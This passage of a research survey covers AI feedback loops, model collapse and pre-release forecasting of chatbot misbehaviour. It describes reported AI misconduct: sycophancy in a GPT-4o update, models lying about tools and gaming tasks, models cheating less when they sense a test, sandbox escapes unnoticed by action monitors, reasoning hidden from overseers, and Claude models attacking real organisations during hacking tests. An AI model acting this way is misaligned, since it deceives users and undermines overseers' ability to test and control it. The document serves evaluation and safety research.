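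Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad answers. Their results show what a model can learn if such users exist, but not how many exist.

Meta published an experiment with real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a program to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart, which happens to about one message in 1,000. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, varying only the weight given to this prediction, and compared them in an A/B test, in which users receive one version at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

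| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye after every message, even when the user hadn't finished.

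The increase of 28% is too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% figure is less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval assumes the prompts are independent, but one person can send many. A design effect of only 1.2 would make the 9.7% result statistically insignificant.

Predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with real hearts across ten earlier models, none of which Han and colleagues had trained directly to get hearts. The prediction also correctly indicated whether hearts would rise or fall for the new models. It still predicted hearts well, but hearts had become a less reliable sign that an answer was helpful. This is Goodhart's law with real users, though much milder than in the simulations. The A/B test compared averages, so it doesn't show whether any version treated susceptible users differently.

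### Training on model-written text

The third loop is slower. Models write a growing share of the text on the web, and developers collect that text to train new models. This may cause damage known as *model collapse*.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) distinguishes two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution, such as rare words and unusual facts. In late collapse, its output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data.

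Rare phrases can disappear within a few generations. Suppose a phrase appears once in a million words, and each new model learns only from a million words written by the previous one. The first sample has a 37% chance of missing the phrase, and if no older text remains, a model that learns only what it has seen can't recover it. The chance that the phrase has disappeared rises to about 73% after five generations and about 84% after ten. A phrase that appears once in 1,000 words is almost certain to survive ten generations. Losing the rare phrase would barely change an average score, because rare phrases make up so little of the text.

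Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. They then trained a series of models, each on text generated by the previous one. Without any of the original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly.

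The two conditions also differed in length of training, so the 10% of real data may not explain the whole difference. The text came from beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out unusual text from the start. This may have sped up the collapse.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that new data replace old data. They trained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the test error rose. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, including the originals, the error stayed the same or fell. The amount of data doesn't explain this, because a growing collection made up entirely of generated stories still led to worse models, though more slowly.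 (The original stories themselves came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" here means only that they came from outside the loop.)

They also analysed a simple case, a series of linear models each trained on data labelled by earlier ones. In the table, the first model's error is 1. The last column shows the error from training on the same total amount of real data, if there are many more data points than parameters.

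| Generation | Generated data replace everything | Replacement, but with a growing amount | Generated data added to real data | Real data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 0.01 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 | 0 |

Much of the dispute is about which columns to compare. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse in this analysis as error that grows without limit, so keeping the old data prevents it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as much higher error than the same amount of natural data would give. By that definition, accumulation also leads to collapse, since the error at generation 10 is about 15 times as high as with real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much generated data can produce a worse model than training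 on real data alone. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) found eight definitions of collapse, some of them conflicting, in 28 papers.

The definitions also help reconcile two claims about small amounts of data. The thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) says that collapse is inevitable under full replacement, but not if even 1% real data is kept. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, proved that in a regression problem even 1% generated data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Both claims can be true. For example, if 1% of the data used to estimate an average are too high by one standard deviation, the estimate will be too high by 0.01 standard deviations however much data there is. That error doesn't grow, but beyond about 10,000 observations it is larger than the sampling error, and collecting more data of the same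 kind hardly helps.

The worst predictions therefore look unlikely as long as developers keep their old data, which *Position* describes as normal practice. A slower loss of quality is harder to rule out. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still warns that a small share of generated data can cause collapse. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that models may gain less from extra data or lose skills.

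The least reassuring evidence is about rare features. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with images of faces, accumulating the data preserved the main differences between people, but the models seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. An evaluation would not detect this loss if its test cases came from generated data, since they would probably lack the same details.

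### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described its failed GPT-4o update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

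Before the release, the offline tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and chose to release the update.

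The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new training reward. A model that has learned to win approval through flattery will look better on a test of approval. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can reward a flattering answer immediately, while the harm from following bad advice may take weeks to appear.

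Unlike simulations, this case provides evidence from real users, who gave good ratings to a model that OpenAI withdrew days later. It is weaker evidence about the cause than the Meta experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its accounts give no results for the same update without the new reward. The three versions in the Meta experiment differed only in one weight, although the resulting failure was milder.

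One case also can't show how often such failures happen. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the April update was one of the five and the other four were fine, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. The failure was fairly easy to notice because it affected the model's general manner. A model that behaved badly with only 2% of its users, as in the simulations, might stay in use for much longer.

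OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, improve its other offline tests and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions or the A/B results looked good.

The new sycophancy tests should help catch a repeat of this failure, but they may miss failures nobody has thought to measure. Volunteers may find more of these, though people who choose to test new models may not resemble the users most at risk. The promise to act on testers' impressions is the most relevant to what happened in April, because OpenAI had those impressions and overrode them. Keeping that promise will probably also delay some updates unnecessarily, since experts can feel uneasy about a harmless change of tone.

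## Pre-release forecasts compared with behaviour after release

The tests that OpenAI ran before its April 2025 update didn't measure sycophancy, so they couldn't predict it. A year later, the company's researchers tried a more general approach. They forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the forecasts with what the model did after release.

### Replaying real conversations

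OpenAI calls the method *deployment simulation*. It starts from conversations that users have already had with the current model. The researchers pick a user's message at random, keep the conversation up to that point and let the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same grader with the same instructions on the new model's replies to users. If the grader is slightly too strict, it will inflate both the forecast and the measured rate, so the two can agree closely even though both are too high.

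*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four GPT-5 models that reason in writing before they answer. Of the 20 categories of behaviour, eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions, and the other nine included lying about what a tool returned and presenting invented facts as true. The researchers left out business customers, OpenAI's own staff, conversations with attached files and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

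For the newest model, GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly. They filed one set on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the replay software and filed a second set on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they made the second set without knowing the results, even though the model had already been in use for weeks. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

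In the notation of performative prediction, a replay estimates R(old, new), the new model's risk on data collected while the old model was deployed. Users experience R(new, new), the new model's risk under the conditions that its own deployment creates. After the release, OpenAI could measure the gap between the two.

### Large and small changes

The researchers compared replay with two simpler methods. One was Challenging Prompts, a test made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already used this test in release decisions. The other method was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

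Replay did best when behaviour changed a lot. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, which the researchers counted as wrong. All three concerned extremist content, for which the test had found no failures in any model. Without those cases, replay was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times out of 10, a much smaller gap. The ties are still a weakness, because a test that every model passes can't show which model is worse. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, about what guessing would give.

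The forecasts of exact rates were fairly good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
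|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay was no better overall than assuming no change. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score depends on how improbable each forecast made the observed number of cases, so common misbehaviours affect it most. Replay's score improved a lot because it predicted that lying about tools would triple, but worsened about as much because of its forecast for fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts, replay would have had the better average. Because the result depends so heavily on one category, it is weak evidence about which method will do better next time.

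The no-change assumption was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories. But a developer can never use it to predict that a release will make something worse. Replay came closer than the no-change assumption to the rate observed after release in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes, both favouring replay. One had weakened the forecasts from Challenging Prompts. The other was a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7. With the corrections, replay beat the rate forecasts from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories instead of 8, and the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047. The researchers say this result should no longer count as confirmatory, even though the p-value is still below the usual 5% threshold.

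### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. They later found it by running an automated audit on a replay of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI would probably have learned of it from a replay before release. This is limited evidence about the audit because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

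For GPT-5.4, replay predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast also implied that the behaviour had almost disappeared since GPT-5.2, when its rate had more than tripled. A developer who trusted the forecast might have stopped working on the problem.

### Imperfect replays and shifting traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because users bring different conversations to the new model. After the release, the researchers could separate these causes. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its real replies. Since the model and conversations were the same, any differences came from the replay software, apart from sampling noise. To isolate the effect of the conversations, they then compared this replay with the original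 one, which differed only in using GPT-5.2's conversations.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the replay software. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating replies through different software from ChatGPT's own. They have since fixed this difference. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search may return different results a month later.

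This is encouraging for the method because engineers can usually improve software more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the two kinds of error can partly cancel, so a more realistic replay could make some forecasts less accurate.

Changed traffic may have a larger effect in other releases. GPT-5.4 was a fairly modest update, and the researchers measured its behaviour from one to three weeks after release, when many users may not yet have found new uses for it. Replay also tests only the next reply. It can't reveal whether a new model would gradually make a conversation worse, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't improve the forecasts much.

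Rates also drifted while the same model was in use. For a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between models. The reverse was true for the categories that varied most. Some of the drift may have occurred because OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during this time.

This makes "the failure rate of GPT-5.2" less definite than it sounds. A large sample from one week can give a precise rate for that week but still be a poor guide to the next. The researchers used conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

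### Public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private traffic, so the study also used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their conversations published. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of the three newest models.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave worse 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes them useful for spotting large differences between models, but too unreliable for most release decisions.

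Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, because most developers don't publish it. Graders often need this reasoning to detect dishonesty, since the reply alone doesn't show whether an invented fact was a mistake or deliberate. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour on WildChat rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than those of other companies, since its conversations came from ChatGPT.

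### Agents and simulated tools

Replay is much harder for agents. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and websites that have since changed. Developers also can't let an unreleased model repeat the task on live systems, because it could cause the harm they are trying to predict.

OpenAI's solution was to have a second language model simulate the tools. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a collection of past tool results, and read-only access to some online services. A judging model then compared real and simulated versions of the same task and picked the one it judged to be real. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information and 49.5%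 of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those with real tools. This is stronger evidence than the judge's guesses, because the judge might miss a difference that still affects an agent's behaviour. The simulator works less well when a new model approaches the task very differently, because the original conversation then helps less.

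### Rare failures and new abilities

OpenAI says that replay can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest adding importance sampling for rarer failures.

Their search for new kinds of misbehaviour also had a limit. They audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kinds, so they could conclude with 95% confidence that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. On a service with a million replies a day, a new misbehaviour just below the limit would still occur almost 30 times a day.

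New abilities are a more basic problem because old conversations contain few requests that test them. If a model gains the ability to control a user's computer, for example, reweighting old conversations can't supply the missing requests. The researchers therefore recommend keeping adversarial tests for severe failures, and warn that their results are not evidence that replay will work after a sudden jump in abilities.

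### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of replay over most tests is that it looks like ordinary use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. This is a form of feedback, because the test can change the behaviour it measures. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) draws a comparison with people, who often behave differently when they know they are part of a study. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that evaluation awareness may similarly lead a model to behave more safely in a test, making the result weaker evidence about real use.

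OpenAI's researchers used three methods to measure GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test. They searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, which means behaving as its developers intend. They also looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will check or grade the answer.

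| | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

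*Scheming* here means secretly working against the developers' intentions. The first column shows only that the tests contain recognisable clues. These were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that the separate copy mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

The 26.8% figure depends almost entirely on one dataset, which tested whether the model would sabotage a safety evaluation. This dataset supplied most of the scheming examples, and the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test 44% of the time in it. In eight of the other 14 scheming tests, the reasoning never mentioned one. Metagaming also varied widely between tests, from zero to 96%, so the average describes few of them well.

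Replayed conversations did much better on all three measures, but the comparison favoured them. GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, so the earlier replies were in its own style. A new model would be continuing a conversation that a different model had begun, and the change in style might reveal that the conversation was a replay.

Two of the three measures also rely on a model's written reasoning, which is becoming a less complete record. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers detect bad behaviour were weakening in AISI's tests, some faster than they had expected.

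According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a chosen subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave a subject out without being told to.

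In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

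AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model that always knew it was being tested but behaved the same anyway would cause no problem for testers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property *evaluation invariance*. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of a test seemed to influence a concrete choice in 43% of audit conversations, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. This measure uses the model's internal activity rather than what it writes. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether awareness made the behaviour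 better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Changing only the clue is the clearest way to measure its effect. For the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting but dishonest shortcut. Some runs began with an extra sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This sentence reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

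Suppose a model cheats on 34% of the tasks it classifies as real and 7% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies every test correctly but mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, a tester will measure a cheating rate of 7%, while the rate in real use will be about 33%.

The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Besides identifying a test, the extra sentence may have reminded the model to behave well, because it mentioned "agent behaviour". Still, peralice's other results fit the same explanation. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments peralice built to tempt models, but it cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws.

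### Real systems mistaken for simulations

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real use as a test. Several Claude models appeared to do this in 2026, during tests of their hacking skills in which they had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. The models had been told they had no internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the exercises connected to the internet. In seven runs, which Anthropic groups into four incidents, models broke into the systems of real organisations.

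In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models' reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic revised this view in September, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

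Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with stronger clues that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When fresh copies of the model were shown single results from the incident without the earlier conversation, they were much more likely to recognise the results as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

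The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns, so stopping was probably luck. A single run can therefore make a model seem more cautious or more reckless than it usually is.

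Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't warned of any of this. The first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs the company searched, or about one in 24,000. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including one. But when Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The failure was rare mainly because those circumstances seldom arose. A handful of runs would have revealed it if anyone had thought to test an exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

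AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had turned on internet access deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%) and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case the model targeted a real software project, though AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. In both sets of tests, the testers had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack.

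The AISI investigation makes it hard to defend Mythos 5's behaviour on the grounds that the model believed its targets were fake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in a simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigation found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

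Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as unreal. Otherwise, any bad result could be excused because the model called it a simulation. Anthropic found that automated monitors which read a model's reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as fake.

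Newer models are harder to judge. In Anthropic's recreation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, but models may be able to recognise that test too.

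Testers can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested with a fixed adjustment, because that awareness can bias results in either direction. In peralice's experiment, a hint that the task was a test made Fable 5.2 more honest, so an ordinary test would underestimate its cheating. In the hacking exercises, a model that thinks its target is simulated may attack more freely than it would in real use, so a test could overestimate the danger.

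More realistic tests would reduce the problem, but they can be more dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that testers had provided internet access because real attackers have it. After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they run. Isolating a test from the internet protects outsiders, but it removes some of the conditions an attacker would have and may give the model more clues that the situation isn't real. OpenAI's simulated tools are a partial solution, though they are least reliable when a new model does something earlier models did not do.

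## Measurements of errors that models share

OpenAI's forecasts and the hacking exercises measured one model at a time. Many organisations now rely on several models together, for example by having one model write a program and another review it. The models' separate failure rates don't determine how often both fail on the same case.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose two checkers miss problems with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. In the formula used by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, the chance that both miss the same problem is

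p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the probability that both checkers would miss an error if their misses were independent, and the second comes from the correlation ρ between their misses. If each checker misses 10% of errors, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Problems that both miss | Chance that the second checker misses a problem the first has missed |
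|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A company that assumes independence when the correlation is 0.5 will expect 1% of problems to get through, when the true figure is 5.5%.

With three or more checkers, even the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them miss the same problem. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of problems, and the misses of each pair correlate at 0.5. The share of problems that all three miss could then be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%. In the worst case, the third checker catches none of the problems that the first two both miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result. To learn how often a whole group fails, testers have to run every system on the same cases and count the joint failures.

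### Independently written programs

In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers hoped to make critical systems reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and selecting the output by vote. The Airbus A310, for instance, used two programs to control its slats and flaps. The calculations behind this idea assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million random cases. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed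 together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight programs failed. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 cases of shared failure, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some students, including students at different universities, made the same subtle mistakes in geometry, so separating the teams didn't make their errors independent. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

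Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

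Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounts for more than half of the 387. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group of three would have been about 0.3.

### Wrong answers that models have in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models' errors, covering over 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time,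 compared with 13% for random choices.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy mattered more. In the first dataset, predicted agreement rises from 60% to about 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a company adds 2 percentage points. A customer who buys a second opinion from another leading developer may therefore get a less independent answer than they expect.

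Random guessing is a low baseline for this agreement, though. Good models answer easy questions correctly, so most of their errors are on hard questions, which often have one tempting wrong option that two well-informed people might also choose. Part of the agreement therefore probably comes from the questions and not from similar training. The cause matters to a developer who wants to make models more diverse, but a user who checks one model's answer with another gets the same false confirmation either way.

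Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a benchmark question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Chen looked for questions that every model gets wrong. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. However, some of the 17 may be faults in the test, since a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail. The best model scored only 83.6%, which is low for 2026, and Chen notes that the automatic grading is sensitive to how models write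 their answers.

The format of a test can also hide shared failures. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice and found almost no sign of questions that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers instead, they all failed the same 10 questions. If dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one is likely to be right by luck.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

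Shared errors can also distort evaluation scores. Suppose a grader that is right 90% of the time answers each multiple-choice question itself and marks a model right whenever their answers match. The table shows the scores it would give to a weaker and a stronger model. The last column assumes that whichever is more accurate, the grader or the model, errs only on questions the other also gets wrong, and that they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong.

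| Model's true score | Score if errors are independent | Score if errors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 86% |
| 95% | 86% | 93% |

With overlapping errors, the gap between the two models shrinks from 15 points to 7. The weaker model gains 6 points because the grader accepts some of its mistakes, and the stronger model loses 2 because the grader marks some of its correct answers wrong.

When Kim and colleagues used models as graders, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The researchers advise testers to calibrate each combination of grader and model against known correct answers.

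Testers often try to solve the problem with a panel of graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To measure how much independent information the panel provided, Kohli used the same design effect that statisticians apply to related test questions:

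effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. No panel with this correlation can exceed 2.6 effective votes, however many judges it has.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. People had disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. This ambiguity matters less for the comparison with people, because the same measure gave 5.8 effective votes for the human annotators.

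Changing the type of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. Some of these shared errors may have occurred because the human raters followed unstated conventions that all the automated judges missed.

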